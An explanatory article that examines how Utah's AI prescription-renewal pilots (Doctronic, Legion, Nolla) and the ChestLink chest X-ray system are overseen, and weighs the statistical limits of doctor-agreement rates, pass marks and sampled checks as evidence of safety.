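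The outcomes of accepted proposals are a poor guide to what would have happened if overridden proposals had gone ahead, because reviewers chose which ones to accept. Comparing reviewers who override at different rates can help. Suppose a clinic assigns cases at random to two doctors, and one overrides 1 percent of proposals while the other overrides 5 percent. If each handles 10,000 cases, about 400 more proposals go ahead under the first doctor. Eight more harmful outcomes among that doctor's patients would suggest that about 2 percent of the extra proposals caused harm. A difference of eight could easily be due to chance, so this method needs a lot of cases.

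### Utah's prescription renewals

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes an AI service called Doctronic, which has let people in Utah renew prescriptions for $4 since January 2026. The service covers about 190 medicines. It asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. To allow the pilot, the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules.

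Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. Doctors review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it is sent, and from then on they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark, but sets no pass mark.

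Descriptions of the first phase differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews. If the phase instead covers only 250 patients in total, doctors might see very few renewals of blood thinners, where a mistake can be much more serious than with vitamins.

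Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April. Its chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the program was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision. This is a reasonable defense of the first phase if the doctors catch the errors, but it isn't evidence that the system could work without them.

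### What Doctronic's agreement figures show

In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9 percent, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Some of those renewals may have been safe, so the 9 percent is not an error rate.

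A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctor does not review renewals that the first approved. Out of 100 recommendations, the first doctor questioned nine, and the second still questioned three of those. If the second doctor had reviewed all 100 and also questioned nine, six of these would have been among the 91 that the first doctor approved, and both doctors would have approved only 85.

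*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is useful because perfect agreement is unrealistic when doctors themselves disagree. But the reviewers judged from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the AI did not find out, every reviewer could approve the same unsafe renewal. Researchers whom Nonalgorithmic cites found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in May whether to require access to patients' health records, and the slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

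Between January and September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That share is much smaller than the 72 percent it recommended for renewal, probably because many requests end before the AI makes a recommendation. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, that is 2 percent, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 4 percent. Two doctors agreeing on a safety problem is better evidence of an error than one doctor requesting a blood test, although both doctors can still miss the same error.

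Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Even if that is correct and the reviewers prevented none, 600 renewals would only rule out an adverse event rate above about one in 200 renewals. The company's own doctors supplied the agreement data, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to check it.

Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal. The company's plans for later phases could make this record less useful. Doctors judged 31 percent of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. If the system approved all of those cases, about one renewal in nine would be of a kind it had previously referred to a doctor, and the old agreement rate would not apply to those renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in the second phase,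 whereas the agreement requires doctors to review every one.

### Pass marks in Utah's other pilots

Utah set numerical pass marks for two other companies. Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, and PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* gives the pass marks for Legion. Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels, including to patients who have never used them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the pass marks for Nolla, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the sample sizes.

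| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | Reviewed afterward | Later checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% monthly | No number set |
| Legion | 250 renewals | 1,000 renewals | Random monthly checks | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% monthly | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91 percent agreement would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests, while its 97 percent figure would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. A pass mark therefore means little unless the regulator also specifies how many doctors review each case and how to count their disagreements.

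Deference can also help a bad system pass, so the regulator would let it work without reviewers sooner. Legion's first test allows at most four disagreements in 250 renewals. If a system is wrong 6 percent of the time and its reviewers reject five correct proposals per thousand, it has about a 6 percent chance of passing when they catch half of its errors. That chance rises to 44 percent if they catch a quarter and to 86 percent if they catch one in ten.

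To guard against this, Nolla's pilot has two doctors review each prescription in the first phase, and a doctor chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. These safeguards would be stronger if one of the two reviewing doctors chose a treatment before seeing the app's proposal.

A *hard stop* is a case that the system must refer to a doctor immediately because the patient does not qualify for the drug. Requiring zero misses is a weak test if few such patients turn up. If 5 of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, an app that misses 45 percent of such cases would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all five. The company could learn much more by testing the app on several hundred fictional patients who should trigger a hard stop, including some who describe their condition vaguely.

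Monthly checks can easily miss rare errors. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 67 renewals a month through September, so a 10 percent monthly sample would contain about seven. If one renewal in 500 contained a serious error, the samples would include one about every six years. Random checks can reveal common problems, but the company also needs to examine complaints, pharmacists' queries and hospital visits.

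### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. Oxipit introduces ChestLink at a hospital in stages, beginning with an audit of old X-rays. Radiologists then check its reports before it starts issuing them alone. The company said pilot sites had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision.

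*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the system on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The hospitals' radiologists had already written their reports, so the system could not have influenced those reports. Specialist chest radiologists reread the images to decide which were abnormal.

The system flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1 percent. The hospitals' original reports had identified about 72 percent, although many of the findings they missed were probably minor. If the researchers had graded the system against those reports, many of its correct flags would have counted as errors.

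The system cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it could have saved radiologists about 8 percent of their total reading. But it also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, including one with a critical finding, so about 8 percent of the 130 X-rays it would have reported alone were abnormal. This is the error rate that matters for unsupervised reporting, and it can't be calculated from the system's 99.1 percent sensitivity alone. The rate was high partly because 72 percent of the patients had abnormal X-rays. It would probably be much lower in a group of mostly healthy people, so a hospital needs to test the system on its own patients.

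### How medicine differs from driving

Medical decisions are often easier to check afterward than driving decisions. A panel can reread an X-ray years later, and a hospital can look up subsequent tests, admissions and deaths.

However, the outcomes are slow to appear. A crash is obvious at once, but a missed lung tumor may take a year or more to cause symptoms. If a company updates its system every three months, a harm that appears after a year comes from a version four updates old. The company then has to argue that the evidence still applies to the current version.

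Patients also differ more than miles on similar streets do. If Doctronic's first 250 patients were spread evenly over about 190 medicines, there would be little more than one case per medicine, and those cases would also differ in age, other illnesses and other drugs. A good overall agreement rate could hide a serious problem with one drug or group of patients.

It can also be hard to tell whether a decision caused a harm. A patient who falls while taking blood pressure medicine might have fallen anyway, so researchers have to compare groups of patients. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a serious problem within a year under ordinary care, and automated renewal raises this to 1.2 percent. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.
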